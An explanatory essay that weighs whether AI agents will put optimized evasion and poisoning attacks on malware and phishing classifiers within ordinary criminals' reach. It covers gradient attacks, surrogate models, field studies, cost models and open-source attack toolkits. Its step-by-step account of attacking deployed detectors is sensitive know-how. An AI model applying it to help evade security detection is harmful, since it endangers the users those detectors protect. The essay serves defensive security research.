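# Will AI automation put sophisticated attacks on machine-learning detectors within ordinary attackers' reach?

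## The gap between research attacks and what attackers do

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels files, messages, web pages or network traffic as malicious or harmless. Email providers use them against spam and phishing (messages and pages that impersonate a trusted company to steal passwords). Antivirus companies use them to catch malicious software, or malware, that no analyst has seen before. Classifiers are also part of endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches a computer's files and behavior and reports to a central service.

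Researchers in adversarial machine learning study attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. Over about two decades, they have published thousands of papers, many of which show a classifier failing on inputs that an algorithm generated to fool it. There is little evidence that criminals use such algorithms, and most of the methods investigators find are cruder. Whether AI will change that depends on why this gap exists, and understanding the possible reasons requires a rough idea of how the attacks work.

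### Evasion and poisoning

Engineers build a security classifier in two steps. First, they write software that turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, which for a file might include its size and the system functions it calls. Current phishing detectors check whether a page looks like that of a well-known brand (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*), so their features often come from a picture of the page. Second, engineers run a learning algorithm on many labelled examples, adjusting the model's weights until malicious examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. The trained model then scores each new input and classifies it as malicious if the score passes a threshold.

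In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that the trained classifier labels it harmless. Spammers learned without any theory to misspell the words that filters associate with spam, or to paste in words from ordinary mail. An advertisement for counterfeit watches with a paragraph of office chatter underneath may score low enough to get through.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters data so that a model trained on it, or a system that retrieves it, behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a spam filter might rate each word by how often it has appeared in spam. If 80 of the 100 past messages containing "invoice" were spam, the word counts heavily against a new message. An attacker who gets 300 innocent messages containing the word into the training data lowers the share from 80% to 20%, so the filter is less likely to block his next fake invoice. A taxonomy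 of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

### What it means to compute a gradient

Researchers mostly study optimized attacks, in which an algorithm searches for the most effective change. Many of these algorithms use the gradient, which a toy example can show in full. Suppose a malware classifier looks at three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: the number of risky system functions a file calls (*x*₁), the amount of encrypted data in it (*x*₂) and the amount of ordinary readable text (*x*₃). Training has produced this score:

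$$g = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3 - 1$$

Files that score below zero pass as harmless. The attacker's file has the values 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so its score is 2.4 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 1 = 2.1, which is clearly malicious.

Cutting the risky calls by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3, cutting the encrypted data by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and adding 0.1 to the text lowers it by 0.2. The gradient lists how much the score changes per unit increase in each feature. Here it is (3, 1, −2), which is the list of weights because the score is linear. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the attacker moves the opposite way, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. Changes of −0.45, −0.15 and +0.30 bring the score to exactly zero, and any further step in that direction makes the label "harmless". The total distance, by Pythagoras, is about 0.56, compared with 0.70 for changing only the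 risky calls, the feature that affects the score most.

In more complicated models the sensitivities vary with the input, so a program takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used this method against detectors of malicious PDF files, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). They found that the search can reach regions where the model had no training examples and its score means little, so they added a term that rewards resemblance to known harmless files. They also advised going well past the border, because a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses it by slightly adjusting the threshold. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade one linear detector.

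### What the attacker has to know

The calculation above assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. With black-box access, he sees only the model's outputs. In the toy case, if the classifier returns its score, he can still work out the whole gradient with four queries, one for the original file and one for each changed feature. With a thousand features, the same method takes 1,001 queries, and more if the classifier returns only "malicious" or "harmless". An attacker can also skip the gradient and try random changes, keeping whichever works best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises this possibility in reply to the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. Random search of this kind is also an optimized attack and still requires outputs from some model.

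When the target answers few queries or none, the attacker can use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that he trains or downloads and can inspect freely. He prepares the attack on the surrogate and hopes it also works on the target. Biggio and colleagues had their simulated attacker train a surrogate on files similar to the target's training data, preferably labelled with the target's own verdicts. How well the surrogate matches the target depends on what the attacker knows about the target, which may be very little for malware detectors. In a talk on which attacks matter, Carlini (2021) said that attackers of malware detectors have almost no query access and know neither the features nor the model.

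The toy calculation ended with three numbers, 0.35, 0.75 and 0.40, but the attacker still has to produce a file that matches them. Researchers say the numbers belong to the feature space and the real file, message or page to the problem space. Suppose the malware needs all its risky calls and all its encrypted data to run. The attacker can then only add text, and even at the maximum of 1, the text lowers the score by 1.8, leaving 0.3. The classifier still labels the file malicious, although the gradient made evasion look easy.

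A change to the numbers a detector uses to classify a file may correspond to no feasible change in the file itself. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues set out the conditions a real attack must meet. The attacker needs transformations that are available to him. The altered object must keep its original function, look plausible, and survive any cleaning the defender applies before classification. Each alteration also changes other features, and these side effects may push the score back up. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning that had appeared in the preceding six years, they counted roughly 40 on malware, many of which dealt only with feature values. An attack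 success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, therefore means little without knowing whether the goal was to produce a list of numbers or a working file.

### What attackers were found doing

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) compared this research with what security companies see. Giovanni Apruzzese of the University of Liechtenstein and Pierazzi, by then at King's College London, wrote it with four people from industry: Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, David Freeman of Meta, and Savino Dambra and Kevin Roundy of the Norton Research Group. They presented it at an IEEE conference in February 2023. The idea grew out of a research seminar the summer before. In their talk, they recalled that industry participants at the seminar kept saying "real attackers guess".

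One of the paper's case studies describes how Facebook fights spam. A post there passes through four layers of defense, whereas in a typical research paper there is only one classifier, which reads the post and returns a verdict to its author. Facebook's first three layers check for automated activity, for fake or stolen accounts, and for behavior unlike that of normal users, such as posting very fast. The content classifier is the last layer. The automation check alone blocks attacks that depend on sending many queries in a short time. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response on another day. Having the content classifier's gradient would therefore be of limited use to him.

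Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks, first by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that then held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector built from several image classifiers, which processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022. Among the inputs linked to the 40 most-imitated web domains, 9,174 had scores too uncertain for an automatic decision. Two of the researchers went through these by eye and stopped after 4,600 screenshots, when they had found 100 pages that looked like possible attempts at evasion. The other pages they viewed were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

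The 100 pages relied on simple visual tricks, often several at once. Of these pages, 25 showed the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used some of these methods against text-recognition software for decades. There was no sign that the attackers had used gradients, though the researchers wrote that they could not rule it out, because you can't tell from a finished page whether its maker calculated the changes or guessed.

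The sample also includes only pages the detector was unsure about. A well-optimized attack of the kind Biggio and colleagues recommended would have been confidently classified as harmless, so the analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and cause real trouble for a deployed detector, but weaker evidence that nothing more refined was getting past it.

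### The 2021 evasion contest

The remaining case study is a contest, which gives more detail about effort. The security company CUJO AI gave contestants ten artificial phishing pages and black-box access to seven detectors. They had to get every detector to put each page's probability of phishing below 0.1 without changing how the page looked on screen. They earned one point for each detector that each page evaded, up to 70, and the number of queries broke ties. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), nine contestants took part over six weeks and four got a perfect score.

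| Place | Points | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | 42 |

The winner's attack used the fewest queries, which is how the research literature usually measures the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that it was also the slowest. Two people worked on it and finished on the last day, whereas the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. Calendar days are a rough guide, since nobody recorded hours. The fourth-placed entrant seems to have automated the search, using more queries to save labor. But making many queries did not guarantee a high score, since the contestant in last place made 110,222 and scored three points.

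The winners were two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky. They say they first considered copying the detectors with surrogate models, but dropped the plan because the leading entry had used so few queries. Instead, they relied on what they knew about how phishers disguise pages. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of that chronology but agree that the team might have used surrogates if there had been no public leaderboard. The scoring rule thus pushed contestants toward crafting attacks by hand, and the result shows what works when queries are scarce.

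A parallel contest on malware tested gradient-based attacks more directly. Another Kaspersky team trained a neural network on a public dataset and used its gradients to alter malware files. The files fooled the team's own models, including some of quite different design, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was so poor that almost any change fooled it. The team then studied which features mattered and modified the files by other means, reaching a provisional score good enough for second place. It finished sixth because some of the files no longer passed the contest's check that they behaved as before. Kaspersky attributes this partly to differences between its own test system and the organizers'. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners of a similar contest a year earlier beat every detector with a simple, known technique. Those detectors included the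 best defensive entry, which stopped 77% of all the malware submitted.

### Research priorities and practical access

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Of these 88, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran their experiments on images, compared with 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A fifth experimented on real deployed systems. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work. The papers also used terms inconsistently, with one paper's "gray-box" attacker knowing as much as another's "white-box" attacker.

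They therefore recommend describing what the attacker knows about the whole system, counting costs on both sides, working with industry, and publishing code without fear of blame. The argument about cost is the one that bears on AI. In an online exchange that the paper reproduces, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expense of an attack lies in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no common mark for defenders to spot, and that optimization "is not the expensive part." He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, the researcher behind the PDF attacks, answered that it depends, since some of the alterations are legitimate changes to a file. He added that his group had never set out to beat a complete antivirus product.

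Later work has not overturned the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect intrusions in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites Apruzzese for this and adds no new search. Collections of "real-world" cases also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples, most of them from a catalog kept by the US nonprofit MITRE. In some, academics attacked real products without malice, and in others, success would not have served a real attacker's goals.

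Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems, between April and July 2023, to see how often outsiders could mount the attacks in the literature. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they report that only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one that gave enough access for black-box evasion. Many systems allowed either no queries (36.5%) or unlimited queries (about 16%), and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that fewer than 5% of respondents reported. Of 16 papers on poisoning attacks, 13 assumed that the attacker controlled 10 to 30% of the training data. In the survey, 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could reach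 their training data directly, although many more drew part of it from public sources.

These figures describe AI systems in general, and only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity. True exposure may be higher, because people can only report the openings they know about. Even by these reports, a third of systems were open to black-box evasion. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they examined are possible somewhere in practice, and that researchers tend to assume attackers have more access than they do.

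AI would matter most if ordinary attackers don't use research attacks because they lack the skill. These attackers, criminals or hobbyists without machine-learning expertise, rely mainly on tools made by others, some of them rented through crime-as-a-service, the market where skilled criminals supply less skilled ones. They are unlikely to train a surrogate model or repair a file that the optimization broke. Attack toolkits, which are software libraries of published attacks, already do some of this work. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code and tries again after each failure, might do much of the rest. But Kaspersky's data scientists had the skill, and five of six detectors still caught their gradient attack. The phishers who used blurred logos may never have needed that skill. It is unclear whether optimized attacks stay out of criminal use because attackers lack expertise,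 because they lack access to the models, or because simpler tricks still work.

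## The argument that AI will close the gap, and what "within reach" means

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is that AI will greatly reduce the cost of work that used to take experts months, a cost that has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. They separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Throughput uplift might only mean more phishing pages with blurred logos, but capability uplift could bring optimized attacks into ordinary criminal use.

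### Sophisticated attacks and ordinary attackers

Threat analysts usually apply the word "sophisticated" to attackers rather than attacks. *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, part of the STIX standard for sharing threat information, ranks attackers by skill. At the top are "innovators", who can write their own programs for almost any technology and develop most new attack techniques. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, reproduces a much lower entry, the "practitioner", who can use public hacking tools but cannot write or alter them. In a later version of the standard, *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* separates skill from resources, because a highly skilled attacker may have little money and an unskilled one may have a crime ring's funding.

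When attackers can use AI, "sophisticated" is more useful as a description of the attack than of the attacker, because a practitioner with a coding agent might carry out an attack he could never have devised. A sophisticated attack on a security classifier is an optimized attack that works in the problem space, meaning that the altered file, message or page still does its job. Handmade tricks don't count, however well they work, but poisoning does if an algorithm chose the planted data.

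The ordinary attacker is close to the STIX practitioner, but he specifically lacks expertise in machine learning. He may be an experienced fraudster or even a good programmer. To evade a malware detector through optimization, an attacker needs one kind of expertise to find a change that fools the detector and another to keep the malware running. Certifiers of secure hardware rate attacks that need such a combination as much harder. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives an attack two points if devising it takes an expert and five if it takes experts in strictly different fields.

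An attack is within an ordinary attacker's reach if he can make it work against a real, current target, with tools or help he can get, at a price he can pay, and without first learning machine learning. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying security products, rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment they require. For attacks on classifiers, these reduce to three conditions:

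- **Skill:** he, or something working for him, can choose a method, run it and repair what breaks.
- **Access:** he can inspect the detector, query it, or find a surrogate close enough to it.
- **Money and computing power:** he can pay for the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found diminishing returns from a wider search, so a huge budget may not help much.

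Motive is a fourth condition. The other three determine whether he can carry out the attack, and motive determines whether he will.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a criminal rents a service that an expert built. He uploads a file and gets back a version that an algorithm has altered to evade a particular antivirus product. ENISA scores the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and assumes that a different person repeats it from a script. The renter needs almost no skill, so the attack is within his reach for as long as the service works, though AI may have had no part in making it so. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, observe that attackers who go after large numbers of victims mostly take their attacks from a shared pool, partly through underground markets, rather than build their own. One expert could therefore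 supply thousands of customers, so if nobody sells optimized evasion at scale, the customers' lack of skill can't be the whole reason.

Someone who clicks a button in a packaged tool is a similar case, except that nobody maintains the tool for him. ENISA notes that weaker attackers usually get less out of equipment, but makes an exception for tools that need little expertise and that others distribute freely. Common Criteria likewise warns that easily available information can substantially raise what an attacker can do. Still, many tools work only on the model their author tested. The attack is within reach if the tool produces a working file that gets past the real target, but the target's next update may put it out of reach again because the user cannot adapt the tool.

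The hardest case to classify is an attacker who asks an agent for an undetected file and doesn't know what method it uses. The answer depends on what the agent did, whether or not the attacker understands it. If the agent ran a search against a detector or a surrogate, and the file works, the attacker has carried out an optimized attack. If it applied an old disguise that any malware author could have used, AI has made a simple attack easier, which may do just as much harm but does not close the gap. An agent that keeps rewriting a file until a scanner passes it is somewhere in between. If it uses each result to choose the next change, it is running a crude black-box search, which counts as optimized. Checking a finished file once does not count as optimization.

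### The argument in five premises

With these definitions, the argument that AI will bring optimized attacks into ordinary use runs as follows:

1. Ordinary attackers do not use optimized attacks because they lack the skill.
2. AI supplies the skill.
3. Ordinary attackers can meet the other practical conditions, namely access, money and computing power.
4. Optimized attacks then pay better than simple ones.
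5. Attackers notice this and adopt them.

Premises 1 to 3 are about whether attackers can carry out the attacks, so if all three hold, AI puts the attacks within reach. The last two premises are about whether attackers will carry them out, and they can be false even if every criminal has a capable AI agent.

The claim that attackers lack skill would be wrong if criminals who have machine-learning expertise, or can afford to hire it, also stick to simple methods. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that hold attackers back most, because making any other stage easier changes little. If access is the bottleneck, even perfect instruction in optimization would help attackers little.

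A trial could refute the claim that AI supplies the skill if it showed that ordinary users with AI agents did no better against working detectors than users without them. Success against academic models would not settle the question, because *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI attacks on published defenses, notes that research code is smaller and messier than production code. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale, after a Gemini 2.0 model solved 11 of 50 security challenges, but that model is far behind current ones.

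Premise 3 fails if real detectors give outsiders no usable output and attacks prepared on surrogate models don't work on them. Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than outsiders do, which gives some reason to suspect this. If criminals ignored an available, cheap and profitable tool for a long time, that would be evidence against adoption. Telemetry alone couldn't show that they had ignored it, because a finished page doesn't reveal whether its maker computed the changes. Sales listings and captured tools would be better evidence.

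Premise 4 is different, because it depends on a comparison that one can write down.

### When an optimized attack pays better

In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said that a real attacker picks the cheaper of two strategies that reach his objective. That is right if both work equally well. If the more expensive one works more often, the attacker has to weigh the extra successes against the extra cost.

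Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of this kind. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. To compare two ways of evading a detector, it is easier to count per attempt. Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of a success and *C* the cost of an attempt, with *o* for optimized and *s* for simple. The attacker expects to earn *pV* − *C*, so he does better with the optimized attack when

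$$p_o V - C_o > p_s V - C_s,$$

which rearranges to

$$(p_o - p_s)\,V > C_o - C_s.$$

The left side is the value of the extra successes, and the right side is their extra cost. Dividing by the difference in success rates gives the *V* above which switching is worthwhile.

The following numbers are invented. A simple attack succeeds 50% of the time and an optimized one 70% of the time. AI cuts the cost of the simple attack from $100 to $50 and the cost of the optimized attack from $5,000 to $200.

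| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value above which switching pays | $24,500 | $750 |
| Expected profit at *V* = $1,000: simple | $400 | $450 |
| Expected profit at *V* = $1,000: optimized | −$4,300 | $500 |
| Expected profit at *V* = $500: simple | $150 | $200 |
| Expected profit at *V* = $500: optimized | −$4,650 | $150 |

With AI, an attacker who earns $1,000 per success switches to the optimized attack, but one who earns $500 does not. The second attacker could afford the optimized attack and profit from it, but the simple attack earns him more. Evidence that a criminal could profit from an optimized attack is therefore not enough to show that he would use one.

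AI's effect on simple attacks matters too. They already cost little, so making them free would raise the threshold only from $750 to $1,000. Their success rate matters more. If AI also writes better phishing text or more varied disguises, and simple attacks then succeed 60% of the time, the threshold doubles to $1,500 and the first attacker goes back to simple methods.

A small failure rate can have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable language models are still useful to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is true of one attack in isolation, but in the comparison above, a 10% loss lowers the optimized attack's success rate from 70% to 63%, which removes about a third of its advantage and raises the threshold to roughly $1,150.

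Carlini and colleagues also measured this kind of trade-off in a different criminal task, searching half a million emails from the energy company Enron for secrets. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with a precision below 70%. A language model found more than 600 at over 95% precision, but even the cheapest models cost about $60 to $100, at least 40 times as much. The researchers estimated that the language model was still worth using if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

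### Failed attempts and one-off costs

The condition leaves out what happens when an attack fails. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, include a penalty for failure, for instance because each failed attempt teaches the defender something. If a failure costs *R*, the condition becomes

$$(p_o - p_s)(V + R) > C_o - C_s.$$

A penalty makes the more reliable attack more attractive. With *R* = $300, the attacker who earns $500 per success would now switch, because the gain of 0.2 × ($500 + $300) = $160 exceeds the extra cost of $150.

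But an optimized attack may fail many times before it finds an input that works. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticizes researchers for treating all queries alike, when a query flagged as malicious may lead to blocking or human review. It describes how Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to avoid such queries. The stealthier versions still made a few hundred flagged queries, enough to alert a defender. These failures count toward *C*ₒ even when AI automates the attack.

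Samsinger and colleagues assume that every attack has the same initial cost, for work such as researching the target and training a surrogate, so this cost drops out of their comparison. But the initial cost is the most important one for the question of AI. Suppose that $4,900 of the original $5,000 was for development and $100 was for each use. An attacker would pay $5,000 to use the attack once, but only $104.90 per attempt to use it 1,000 times. Switching would then be profitable above about $25 per success, even without AI.

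So if large criminal operations did not switch before AI, development cost alone doesn't explain why. Either the gain in success was small, or they couldn't reuse the work enough times. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos has said that the expense is in building a tool that produces varied attacks, which fits the second possibility. Copies of one evasive file soon give defenders a pattern to block, so the attacker can spread the cost over fewer attacks. AI would help attackers most if it kept producing new variants cheaply.

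One-off costs also affect when attackers switch to new attacks. Allodi and colleagues model an attacker whose old attack earns less as victims update their software and the number of open targets shrinks exponentially. A new attack has a large up-front cost, so he waits until the old one has lost enough of its value. They tested this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. As the model predicts, attackers mostly used one weakness per software version, preferred easy ones and were slow to adopt new ones. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study of over a million systems, found that an attack lasted about two years before another replaced it. The pace depended more on how often the software changed than on how long attackers had known of a weakness.

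These studies are about software flaws, and vendors may update detectors much faster than people install patches. Even so, the studies give some reason to expect a delay between an attack becoming worthwhile and attackers adopting it. Cheaper development would shorten the delay, though attackers would take longer to switch if an old trick still worked.

### The objection that simple methods suffice

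In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris argue against premise 4. They say that someone with enough access for a white-box attack usually has an easier way to do the same damage. An intruder who could secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily edit the patient's record. Malware authors can buy "packing", which hides a program's contents from scanners, so they don't need machine learning. The paper's claim that packing evades all modern antivirus systems is too broad, since EDR also watches what a program does when it runs, but packing can be the better choice without working everywhere.

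Optimized attacks also lose much of their advantage when the attacker knows little about the model. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded every time with full knowledge of the model but at most a third of the time with imperfect knowledge. If a simple trick works half the time, *p*ₒ is below *p*ₛ, and optimization isn't worthwhile however cheap it becomes. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls simple blind changes the most practical attacks because they require no queries and no knowledge of the model.

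Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not yet adopt robust models, which are trained to resist optimized attacks. Such training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In their simplest calculation, the most accuracy worth giving up is the normal model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are optimized attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate, with such attacks making up 1% of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points.

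That calculation favors robust models because it assumes they are as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. Samsinger and colleagues used measurements from an image classifier whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% after robust training. By the simple formula, the robust model would be the better choice once attacks exceeded about 8% of inputs. Samsinger and colleagues put the threshold at about 17% after including the robust model's actual failures. Both calculations treat the share of attacks as fixed, but it might grow if optimized attacks became easier to carry out.

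Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can buy and study on their own computers, such as consumer antivirus software. Outsiders studied Cylance's detector this way and found a way to make malicious files look harmless to it. For such products, Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies.

They also answer their own objection. They write that if a company improves only its standard security and its model's ordinary accuracy, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. In the worked example, the attacker who earned $500 per success kept to simple methods because they worked half the time. If better defenses cut that to 35% and the optimized attack still works 70% of the time, the extra successes are worth an average of $175 per attempt and cost $150, so he switches. Better defenses against blurred logos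 and pasted-in text therefore make an optimized attack worth more by comparison.

The reply depends on which defense improves. Retraining a classifier on known tricks encourages optimized attacks, but adding independent layers discourages them. If the company adds a separate check that stops half of all attacks, regardless of how they got past the classifier, the success rates fall to 25% and 35%. This halves the difference between them and doubles the value at which switching pays, to $1,500. Facebook's checks for automation and fake accounts work roughly like this.

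An attacker whose simple tricks stop working can also look for a weaker target. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make this more attractive, since software with few users is often poorly protected but has not been worth a human attacker's time. But a bank's attackers may not find an equally rich victim elsewhere, and Raff and colleagues name banks and governments among the organizations that should worry about optimized attacks now. The groups that can profit from robbing a bank, though, are also the most likely to have been able to pay an expert already. Ordinary attackers mostly rely on many small successes, so by this reasoning they would be among the last to switch to optimized attacks.

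## What open-source attack toolkits automate

Free software libraries reduced the skill that an optimized attack requires before AI did. Since 2016, anyone who can write a little Python has been able to download them and run published attacks on machine-learning models. If ordinary attackers avoided these attacks because the mathematics was beyond them, the libraries should have made some difference by now.

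### The libraries and their makers

The best-known early toolkit is CleverHans. The documentation for version 1.0 lists Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley of Pennsylvania State University as maintainers. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version with 11 attacks.

One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every feature by the same amount, up or down, whichever pushes the classifier toward a mistake. In the earlier toy example, the attacker's file had the values 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 2.1. Lowering the first two values by 0.35 and raising the third by 0.35 brings the score to zero. CleverHans does the same calculation for neural networks with far more inputs. But the user has to supply the model and the feature values, and CleverHans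 returns only new feature values (here 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45), which can't be run as a program.

Papernot and colleagues had two defensive uses in mind. Developers could train models on the altered inputs to make the models harder to fool, and researchers could test defenses against a standard version of each attack. Otherwise, a defense might look strong only because somebody had programmed the attack badly.

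Other groups followed with similar aims. *Foolbox* (2017), from a laboratory at the University of Tübingen, introduced a toolkit for measuring and comparing how easily models are fooled. IBM launched the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in April 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes ART as intended for researchers who run large experiments and developers who want to secure their applications. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, a guide updated in March 2026, Cankurt counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses in the toolkit.

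These libraries grew out of research on images. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* described ART, a few months after its launch, as mainly for visual recognition systems. *secml* (2019) noted that the popular toolkits attacked almost only deep neural networks, and presented a library from the University of Cagliari in Italy that added attacks on other kinds of model. The focus on images matters because a picture tolerates small changes almost anywhere, whereas a program may crash if a single byte is wrong.

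Two toolkits deal with malware directly. The security company Endgame released gym-malware in 2017, an environment in which a learning program finds by trial and error which changes get a Windows file past a detector. SecML Malware, built on the Cagliari library, is closer to a finished tool. *secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) lists seven white-box and eight black-box attacks, all of which alter real Windows programs in ways meant to preserve their behavior.

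Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021, began as a set of scripts for attacking particular models. Microsoft turned it into a tool that uses one set of typed commands to run attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a library for text classifiers. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (December 2021) announced support for web pages and Windows programs.

Some of these projects are now dormant. The dates below come from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, except those for ART, which come from Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

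| Toolkit | Started by | Year | Latest code change | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University | 2016 | April 2024 | Ecosyste.ms, September 2025 |
| Foolbox | University of Tübingen | 2017 | December 2025 | Ecosyste.ms, June 2026 |
| ART | IBM | 2018 | December 2025 | Good First Issue, December 2025 |
| SecML Malware | University of Cagliari | 2019 | September 2025 | Ecosyste.ms, November 2025 |
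| Counterfit | Microsoft | 2021 | October 2023 | Ecosyste.ms, March 2025 |

ART is the best maintained, with a new version released in July 2025. Foolbox still gets occasional changes, but its last packaged release is more than two years old, according to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, which also counted 5,660 downloads in a month. Counterfit, which most resembles a hacker's tool, has gone longest without maintenance. The project page for Microsoft's *Counterfit* still lists Windows and macOS support as work in progress.

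### The steps of an attack on a deployed detector

Running the algorithm is one part of a longer job. To get a malicious file past a detector that a company actually uses, an attacker has to:

1. identify the target, meaning which detector protects the victims and roughly how it works;
2. get access to it, or build a surrogate;
3. choose an attack that suits the model and the access, and run it;
4. adapt the attack to the input format, so that it alters a file and not just a list of numbers;
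5. keep the file working;
6. check the result against the deployed product.

| Step | CleverHans, Foolbox, ART | SecML Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | User | User |
| Access or surrogate | User, though ART has methods for copying a model that answers queries | User, though research models come with the library |
| Choose and run the attack | User chooses, library runs | User chooses, library runs |
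| Adapt to the format | User | Library, for Windows programs |
| Keep the file working | User | Library, by limiting the kinds of change |
| Check the result | Library, but only on the model the user supplies | Library, but only on the model the user supplies |

Counterfit's column would look much like that of the general libraries, with less programming.

An experiment on a real product shows what work an attack involves. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers attacked Kaspersky's malware detector. The detector runs in the cloud, but software on the user's computer extracts the features, so the researchers reverse-engineered that software to learn what the features were. They then scanned malicious and clean files with the product, trained surrogate models on its verdicts, and wrote their own gradient-based algorithm for altering programs. Most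 of the altered files evaded the product.

A general library could have calculated the gradients but done little else. Kaspersky prepared its own gradient attack for the 2021 contest on a public dataset, and it mostly failed. The attack that worked used a surrogate model built from the target's own features and verdicts, which no toolkit provides. The two attacks had different targets, so the comparison is loose.

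Choosing the attack is not trivial either. Demetrio and Biggio tested SecML Malware on MalConv, a research neural network that detected all of their malware before they altered it. With white-box access, the best attack cut detection to 5% and the worst only to 80%. With black-box access and 500 queries, detection ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the attack. One kind of change reduced detection to 45% when the attack could use gradients and had no effect when it couldn't.

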